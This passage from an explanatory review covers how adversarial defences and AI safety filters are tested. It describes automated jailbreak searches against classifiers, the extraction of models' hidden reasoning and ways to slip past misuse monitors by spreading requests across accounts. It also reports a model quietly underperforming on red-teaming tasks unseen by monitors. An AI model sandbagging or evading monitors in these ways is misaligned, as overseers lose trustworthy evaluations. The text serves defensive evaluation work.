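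Most of the failures on research code happened before the agent had launched an attack. The agent had to work through four stages, and this is how many of the 51 implementations each model got through:

| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 15 | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 12 | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 8 | 13 |
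| Make a many-step attack work | 6 | 11 |

No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31%. Old code doesn't make a classifier robust, so an agent's failure is evidence for a defence only if the log shows that the attack ran.

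The failures at later stages look more like the mistakes people make. Once, the agent produced a "gradient" that was just the sum of the image's pixels, which the software accepted but which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence had masked gradients and the many-step attack stalled, the agent never found the remedy. Even giving the agent the published paper that showed how to break the defence made no significant difference.

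The software around the model also mattered. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, and agents succeeded only after the researchers split the job into the four stages. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, an agent is worth running before asking an expert, even if it succeeds only a fifth of the time.

These scores are for models from early 2025. Carlini and colleagues expected rapid change, noting that agents had improved from 4% to 55% on a software repair test in under a year. By March 2026, the Claudini project had found that agents could improve on published attack algorithms, mostly by recombining them.

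### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Automation mattered more for language model filters, where human testers were finding less and less. In one bounty programme for Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to build a method by January 2027 that finds at least as much as all its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding and declared the goal met on 6 October.

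Anthropic's system, Anvil, runs several independent copies of Claude at once, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's November post. Each copy sends requests to the guarded model, reads the replies and changes its approach. Researchers can also supply starting strategies.

For the main comparison, Anthropic ran Anvil on the same eight questions against three generations of classifier, 24 pairings in all. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the bounty hunters in 23 pairings and tied with them in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* notes that Anvil was compared with the best human submissions from programmes held between 20 April and 11 September, and that Anthropic released the results without independent validation.

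The 24 pairings provide much less evidence than 24 independent tests would, because they reuse eight questions and the classifiers are successive versions of one design. Some of the human results are also easy to beat. Testers in the seven-week programme seem to have found nothing on half the questions, so any working jailbreak would do better there.

Comparing hours with weeks exaggerates Anvil's advantage. The 430 hours spread over seven weeks are about the work of one and a half full-time people, whereas Anvil's copies worked in parallel around the clock. Comparing equal numbers of requests is better, and Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average.

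Severity is hard to measure. In a proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe one is, so it had to use its own scale. Anvil may also have had better information, because it has tools for probing the classifier's scores, which participants in Anthropic's earlier paid programmes didn't get. If the 2026 bounty hunters didn't get them either, part of the difference comes from access rather than skill.

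### Outside experts and the strategies Anvil missed

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside specialists on hacking tasks in a simulated environment. Six tasks and four guarded models again made 24 combinations. The specialists tried 22 and reported success on 11. Anthropic found that in nine of those 11, the specialists had used a second model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the code. It counted a success only if the guarded model did all the work, which left two. Anvil succeeded on all 24 under the same rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each.

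The strict rule makes sense for testing the filter because it measures what an attacker can make the guarded model do. But a real attacker would be willing to use a second model. If success means that the attacker completed the task, the specialists did much better than two out of 22.

People still used a wider range of strategies than Anvil. Anthropic sampled the attack records from the biology tests, and Claude sorted the strategies into 54 kinds. People and Anvil both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. The strategies that only people found had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil found.

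The 18 human strategies may still be harmful despite the low score. Anvil scored higher than people on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it might also have outscored them on the ones it missed. Since researchers can give Anvil starting strategies, a few people with unusual ideas could be more useful working with it than they were on their own. The count is also rough, because it depends on samples and on how finely Claude divided the strategies.

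### Counting requests per success

When an automated attacker eventually beats every version of a filter, researchers can't use its success rate to compare the versions. Anthropic therefore also counts how many requests an attack takes. In one series of tests, Anvil tried to make Claude models reveal their hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and users aren't supposed to see. The researchers measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of its test sessions had produced a substantial leak.

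If every request had the same independent chance p of success, that number n would satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1/2, which gives n ≈ 0.69/p for small p.

For Claude Opus 5.5, n rose from 2,631 with an early version of the filter to 9,003 with the current one. In this simple model, the chance per request fell from about 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 13,000. Real requests aren't independent, because Anvil learns from the replies, but the model shows why the count is useful. These are the success rates it implies for attackers with different budgets:

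| Requests | Early filter | Current filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 54% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A tester with the largest budget would conclude that the filter hadn't improved, while one with the smallest would see a threefold improvement but might think the current filter was nearly safe. Counting requests avoids both mistakes, as long as at least half the sessions eventually succeed. Redwood's time to failure is a similar measure, but counting requests also removes the effect of running many copies at once.

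The opposite approach is to measure a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt will break each of 54 models. On chemical weapons questions, the figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures make it easy to compare many models, but a buyer can't use them to tell how long either model would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

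Request counts also need a baseline, since some tasks take many messages even without a filter. Most of the hacking tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. The ratio between the two counts is a better measure of the filter than the raw count because it removes much of the effect of task difficulty.

The most quoted comparison between Anvil and human experts is imprecise because it uses the time to a single event for each side, which can vary a lot. Anvil found its first substantial leak of hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient, but the ratio is too uncertain to use in a forecast.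 Much firmer evidence of Anvil's efficiency is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

### Comparing the tests with live traffic

Anthropic checked whether gains against Anvil went along with gains against real users who were trying to extract hidden reasoning:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
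| Fixed set of attacks: share missed by the filter | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil on Fable 5.1: requests needed | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic on Opus 5: extraction success | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic on Fable 5.1: extraction success | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The filter's miss rate on fixed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, while an adaptive attacker needed only three times as many requests. Testing on fixed attacks alone would have greatly overstated the gain.

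For Fable 5.1, live success fell to zero, which is better than the Anvil test can account for. If the chance of success per request falls to a third, an attacker with the same budget keeps at least a third of the old success rate, or about 11%. One possible reason for the difference is that many real attackers reuse old attacks instead of adapting, in which case the static test describes them better.

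Another reason is that Anthropic changed more than the filter. 智东西 reports the company's own warning that it had made other improvements in the same period and couldn't credit the whole fall to Anvil. Some of these may be the methods in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which concerns organised campaigns to copy a model's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. If those campaigns made many of the extraction attempts, stopping them would have lowered the live figure even with the old filter.

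A live success rate also covers only the attempts that the company recognises, so it would leave out attacks that got past both the filter and the monitoring.

### A result that belongs to the attacker too

Anvil breaks more defences when a stronger Claude model runs it. The number of requests per successful attack therefore falls as attacking models improve, even if the filter stays the same. A better attacking model that needed only a third as many requests would cancel the whole gain on Fable 5.1. To find out whether a filter has improved, testers have to attack the old and new versions with the same model.

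An attacking model may also hold back effort. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed when asked to attack other AI systems for safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A tester who saw few successful attacks from such a model might conclude that the filter works. Testers can check for this by including a filter with a known weakness, much as testers of image classifiers plant adversarial examples. If the agent doesn't find that weakness, its failures against other filters are little evidence that those filters are robust.

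Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked. Starting from these sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the filters in the same order. But designers who keep adjusting a filter against the same 79 starting points may block those strategies and little else. Occasionally running a full search without the library would show whether that had happened.

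### Who gains from cheap attacks

Automation makes evaluation fairer. A small research group can now run a first adaptive attack on its defence for a few dollars, without persuading an expert to spend a week on it. Testers can also run the same agent with the same budget against every defence, so the ranking no longer depends on which defences interested a good attacker.

Scores still depend on how much the tester spends, and a defence looks more robust when its designers can afford only a short search. Suppose two companies start with the same filter, which has one weakness that each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding. Suppose also that a company that finds the weakness can repair it without creating another. A company that tests with 50,000 requests has a 0.7% chance of missing the weakness, while one that tests with 5,000 has a 61% chance. An attacker who later sends 20,000 requests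 will find it 86% of the time if it is still there. The attacker therefore has about a 52% chance of breaking the filter tested with 5,000 requests, and about a 0.6% chance of breaking the one tested with 50,000.

Large developers have other advantages besides computing power. Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system succeeded on 75 with a similar budget, so the design of the attacking software matters a lot. Permission to use the model also matters a lot. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anthropic can switch those safeguards off, but outside researchers who want to repeat the experiment need its help to do so.

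The same obstacle slows criminals, at least while the strongest attacking models are well guarded. Anthropic warns that models copied from leading ones can be nearly as capable but lack comparable safeguards. Someone with such a model could run a similar search without permission, and honest outside testers could have weaker tools than the attackers they are meant to imitate.

Defenders are also automating repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*,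 Skye and Eam (2026) gave an agent 12 hours to restore a small model's safe behaviour, which someone had removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen its final version.

Hidden questions catch an agent that has memorised the visible ones, but they are a fixed test. A more demanding design would have an automated attacker search for new attacks after every repair. As in any adversarial training, the model might learn to resist only that attacker, so the final test should use a different one.

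Companies that offer a model only through their own servers can also look for the blocked requests that a long search produces. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent. Its ratings improve as the model does, so the progress that strengthens attackers also helps defenders somewhat. But the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may miss the cleverest attacks. An attacker can also avoid notice by spreading thousands of requests over many accounts. If a classifier's weights are public, the attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, where the defender can't see the requests.

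## Judging a robustness claim and publishing a break

AI agents have made attacks easier, but most people who come across a new defence will never attack it. They have only a paper, and perhaps some code, to help them decide how far to trust its reported robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance partly for these readers, including conference reviewers.

### Five questions for a new defence

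It makes sense to start with the questions that take the least work:

1. Is the claim testable? The designers should state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, precisely enough for someone to prove them wrong.
2. Can other people run the defence? The designers should release their code and the trained network they tested, ideally with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them.
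3. Who attacked it, and how hard? One attack designed for this defence tells a reader more than a long table of similar standard ones. An attack that the designers also used in training tells them very little.
4. Do the diagnostic checks pass? Besides looking for signs of masked gradients, a reader can check whether doubling the number of attack steps still lowers accuracy. If the designers wrote a new attack, they should have tried it on a defence already known to be weak. They should also have tried a label-only attack, which uses just the classifier's final answer.
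5. Does something simpler do as well? The comparison should include the same network without the defence, and older defences at their corrected figures. If a defence's designers reported 99% and a later attack lowered that to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the defence may still be good, but outsiders can't check. Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to judge a defence solely by their checklist. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, among the strongest defences of its time, didn't satisfy them all.

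### Trying the questions on Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the October 2026 paper, proposes a defence for classifiers that people can reach only by sending queries. An attacker who can read the scores usually watches the gap between the top class and the runner-up, and keeps the changes that narrow it. The defence alters the scores to mislead this search:

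1. It runs the classifier and gets the true scores.
2. It uses the network's gradients to find which changes to the image would affect the gap most.
3. It searches for new scores, close to the true ones, that would send the attacker in as different a direction as possible.
4. It keeps the top class on top, so the classifier's answer never changes.

When Square Attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05, the defence cut its success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 network. On the ImageNet network ViT-B/16, the rate fell from 97.90% to 33.83%. The defence adds about 15% to the running time.

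Most of the claim is testable because the designers name the networks, norms and size limits, allow 1,000 queries per image and link to their code. However, they still need to explain why the total change to the scores averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25 on ImageNet when they had set a limit of 0.5. A total of 0.58 could mean that the top class drops from 90% to 61% and the other classes' scores rise by the same total, which matters to anyone who relies on the scores.

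The designers also offer two theorems, one of which concerns attackers who try random steps and keep those that seem to help. For very small steps, the chance of misjudging a step is at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true direction and the direction indicated by the altered scores. On CIFAR-10 images that angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees, which gives an error rate of about 15%. An attacker who judges 85% of steps correctly should still make progress, so the angle alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 99% to 31%. The altered scores may also vary erratically between nearly identical images.

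The other theorem, about attackers who estimate gradients, is weaker than the designers suggest. It shows that the defense loosens an upper bound on how far such an attacker is from finishing. But a looser bound doesn't prove that the attack takes longer, just as a later delivery deadline doesn't prove that a parcel will arrive later.

### What the two adaptive attacks cover

Gradient Confusion's designers borrowed both of their adaptive attacks from work on earlier defences. One sends the same query ten times and averages the replies, which removes random noise. Gradient Confusion has no randomness, so all ten replies are the same and nine of the queries are wasted. The designers themselves note that averaging can't remove a fixed bias.

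The other is the Pendulum attack, which Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, built against the 2022 defence *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. That defence makes the attacker's loss appear to rise and fall like a wave, so a search for lower loss gets stuck in the dips. After a set number of consecutive failed steps, Pendulum searches for higher loss instead, then switches back when it can't raise the loss any further. On a CIFAR-10 network, it raised Square Attack's success rate against the defence from 45.80% to 81.42%.

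These are the success rates on ViT-B/16:

| Attack | 2022 defence | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Square Attack, L-infinity | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| With ten replies averaged | 21.94% | 24.04% |
| With Pendulum | 40.53% | 30.12% |

The designers don't name the norm for the bottom two rows. It is probably L-infinity, because the plain L2 attack on Gradient Confusion succeeded only 12.38% of the time, and averaging identical replies shouldn't raise that rate.

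If so, both adaptive attacks did worse against Gradient Confusion than the plain attack they were built on. The designers treat 30.12% as the worst case, but an attacker could use the plain version and get 33.83%. Counting every image on which at least one of the three attacks succeeded could give an even higher figure.

The query limit may also have hurt Pendulum's results. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, Pendulum's successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, nearly three times the limit in the Gradient Confusion test.

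### Tests that would settle the claim

Four further tests would say much more:

- A label-only attack. Gradient Confusion never changes the answer, so this attacker gets the same replies with or without the defence.
- More queries, for example 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 per image, until the success rate stops rising.
- Averaging over slightly different copies of the image instead of identical ones. If the altered scores do jump about, this might smooth them out.
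- An attack that uses a stand-in network. The attacker runs the public code on their own network, where they can see both the true and the altered scores, and trains a program to recover one from the other.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) describes a label-only attack that would suit the first test. The attack starts by brightening every pixel and finds how far it has to go before the label changes. It then reverses the direction of the change in one block of the image and checks the label at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still wrong, it searches for a shorter distance. Otherwise, it discards the reversal after that single query. With up to 10,000 queries and the same limit of 0.05, RayS fooled an undefended ImageNet network, ResNet-50, on 99.8% of images. Half of the successes took 296 queries or fewer.

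The Gradient Confusion tests include a network of the same design, but its weights may differ, and the RayS result doesn't show what would happen on ViT-B/16, so the test still needs to be run. If the success rate stayed near a third in all four tests, the claim would be far better supported than it is now. If the label-only attack succeeded much more often than that within 1,000 queries, the defence would mainly stop attackers who rely on the scores.

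A service could more simply return only the label, which takes no extra work and gives a score-based attack no scores to follow. Gradient Confusion is worth the extra work only if its altered scores are still useful, so its designers should compare them with the scores from a simpler defense, such as rounding to the nearest 10%.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose another rival defence that takes little computation, multiplying the logits by a random number. On ResNet-50, one attack succeeded 21.37% of the time against it and 20.17% against Gradient Confusion. On CIFAR-10 it did clearly worse against Square Attack, which succeeded 47.31% of the time, compared with 30.71% against Gradient Confusion. But that comparison drew the random number from between 0.5 and 10. In Dashtbani and colleagues' own tests, widening the range to 1,000 lowered Square Attack's success rate from 59.85% to 43.05%,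 though it also distorted the scores somewhat more.

### Why failed attacks are hard to count

Suppose a company reports that 300 attempts to get past its filter all failed. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the company can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 1%. For n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

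That limit applies only to further attempts from the same source. Suppose one in every 1,000 strategies an attacker might try works every time. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one can keep using it, which raises their success rate from 0.1% to 100%. The 300 failed attempts can't rule this out, even if the company counted them honestly.

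The attempts may also be less independent than they look. Suppose testers took 30 ideas and worded each one ten ways. If the wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

A report of failed attacks is more useful if it records where the attempts came from and whether the attackers were getting closer to success. A search that was still improving when the funding ran out gives much more reason to doubt the defense than one that stopped improving after the first hour.

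### Why broken defences keep getting published

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020), who had helped break the thirteen defences, gave three reasons why conferences had accepted them. Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people with no background in security. Qualified reviewers were too scarce for the 50 to 100 defence papers that each of the main machine learning conferences was receiving, so some papers went to people who couldn't judge them. Designers also have little reason to attack their own work seriously, because if they spend six months on a defence and then break it, they have nothing to publish.

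Carlini added that reviewers seemed to want strong results under every threat model. They rejected good papers with narrower claims, which encouraged the broad claims most likely to be wrong.

The pressure on reviewers has grown. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the NeurIPS conference received over 27,000 submissions that year, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. Unpaid reviewers have a few weeks to read their share, which is rarely enough to get someone else's code running, let alone design an attack on it.

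Reviewers have missed mistakes that are visible without running any code. The 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a defence called AI-Guardian. Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that one of AI-Guardian's charts showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other. Carlini (2023) found AI-Guardian no more robust than a network with no defence, and had GPT-4 write all the attack code. The next year, the same conference accepted Sabre, the defence that Carlini (2024) breaks.

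Breaking a defence also earns less credit than building one. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-tested them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a well-known paper on adversarial examples whose published critique has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. They propose a separate conference track for refutations, with its own peer review. They admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal, but the ten-to-one ratio suggests that they are right about the incentives. Carlini has tried a smaller incentive, offering to buy dinner for whoever first breaks the next such defence published at a top security conference.

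A refutations track would still help only after publication. Requiring submissions to include code that runs with one command would help earlier, particularly now that an AI agent can try a first attack for a few dollars.

### What defenders object to

One complaint is that attackers change the threat model after the fact. The complaint is sometimes justified, as when the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded the size limit by mistake. An attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute the claim, and anyone can check whether an attack stayed within them by measuring how much it changed the inputs.

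Disputes about the attacker's method are harder. Carlini accepts that designers may choose a narrow threat model, but adds that "the defender doesn't get to choose the attack that is used." Under that rule, an attack that used the network's weights would not refute Gradient Confusion, because the claim covers only attackers who send queries. A label-only attack would be fair, because anyone who receives the scores can also see which is highest. Gradient Confusion's designers could reply that they claimed only to stop attacks that use scores. Dashtbani and colleagues avoid this argument by stating that their own defence doesn't work against label-only attacks.

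Defenders also object to assuming that attackers have unlimited budgets. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that forcing an attacker to send more queries raises the cost and makes the attack easier to detect. But the increase has to be large enough to matter. If 1,000 queries cost a dollar, raising the number needed per image from 1,000 to 10,000 costs the attacker an extra nine dollars, which might deter a spammer but not someone forging a single document.

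The third complaint is that attackers dismiss partial gains as failures. The Pendulum result is an example. Its 81.42% success rate shows that the 2022 defence does not stop most attacks. But without a defence, Square Attack fooled the same network 100% of the time, using 115 queries on average. Against the defence, Pendulum failed on almost a fifth of the images and needed about 26 times as many queries where it succeeded. A better attack might remove the defence's remaining advantage, but until somebody publishes one, it is more accurate to call the defence weakened than broken.

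*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is fairer about partial gains than its reputation might suggest. It set out to show that the reported accuracies of thirteen defenses were too high, and it allows that some of the ideas may still improve robustness in another form. It also reports that most of the thirteen defenses did no better than the same network without them.

### Publishing a break

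The four researchers who attacked those defences contacted every team before submitting their paper and offered code or altered images so the defenders could check the results. They tested each defence under the threat model its designers had claimed and released the code for all their attacks.

Contacting the designers doesn't always get you the code needed to test a fix. After breaking the second version of Sabre, Carlini emailed its designers six times in six weeks to ask for the further fix they had mentioned, then asked the conference chairs for help. Carlini still didn't get the code, so he published the break in May 2024, two weeks before the conference, and promised to add any new version. One arrived later that month with about 300 lines of changes, none described in the original paper. Carlini broke that version too and updated the post.

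Six weeks was enough time for the designers to answer, and waiting longer would have let the paper go to the conference unchallenged. But when a defence keeps changing, the attacker should say which version they broke, so that readers don't apply the result to newer code. The designers should describe any component that the defence can't work without.

Correcting the record is harder because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, machine learning conferences generally can't make authors withdraw a paper and have no standard way to attach a correction to one. A reader who finds the original may never learn that the defence failed. The correction spreads mainly through later papers, which should quote the lower figure and name the attack that produced it. Attackers should also correct their own mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did when they published revised figures for Ensemble everything everywhere.
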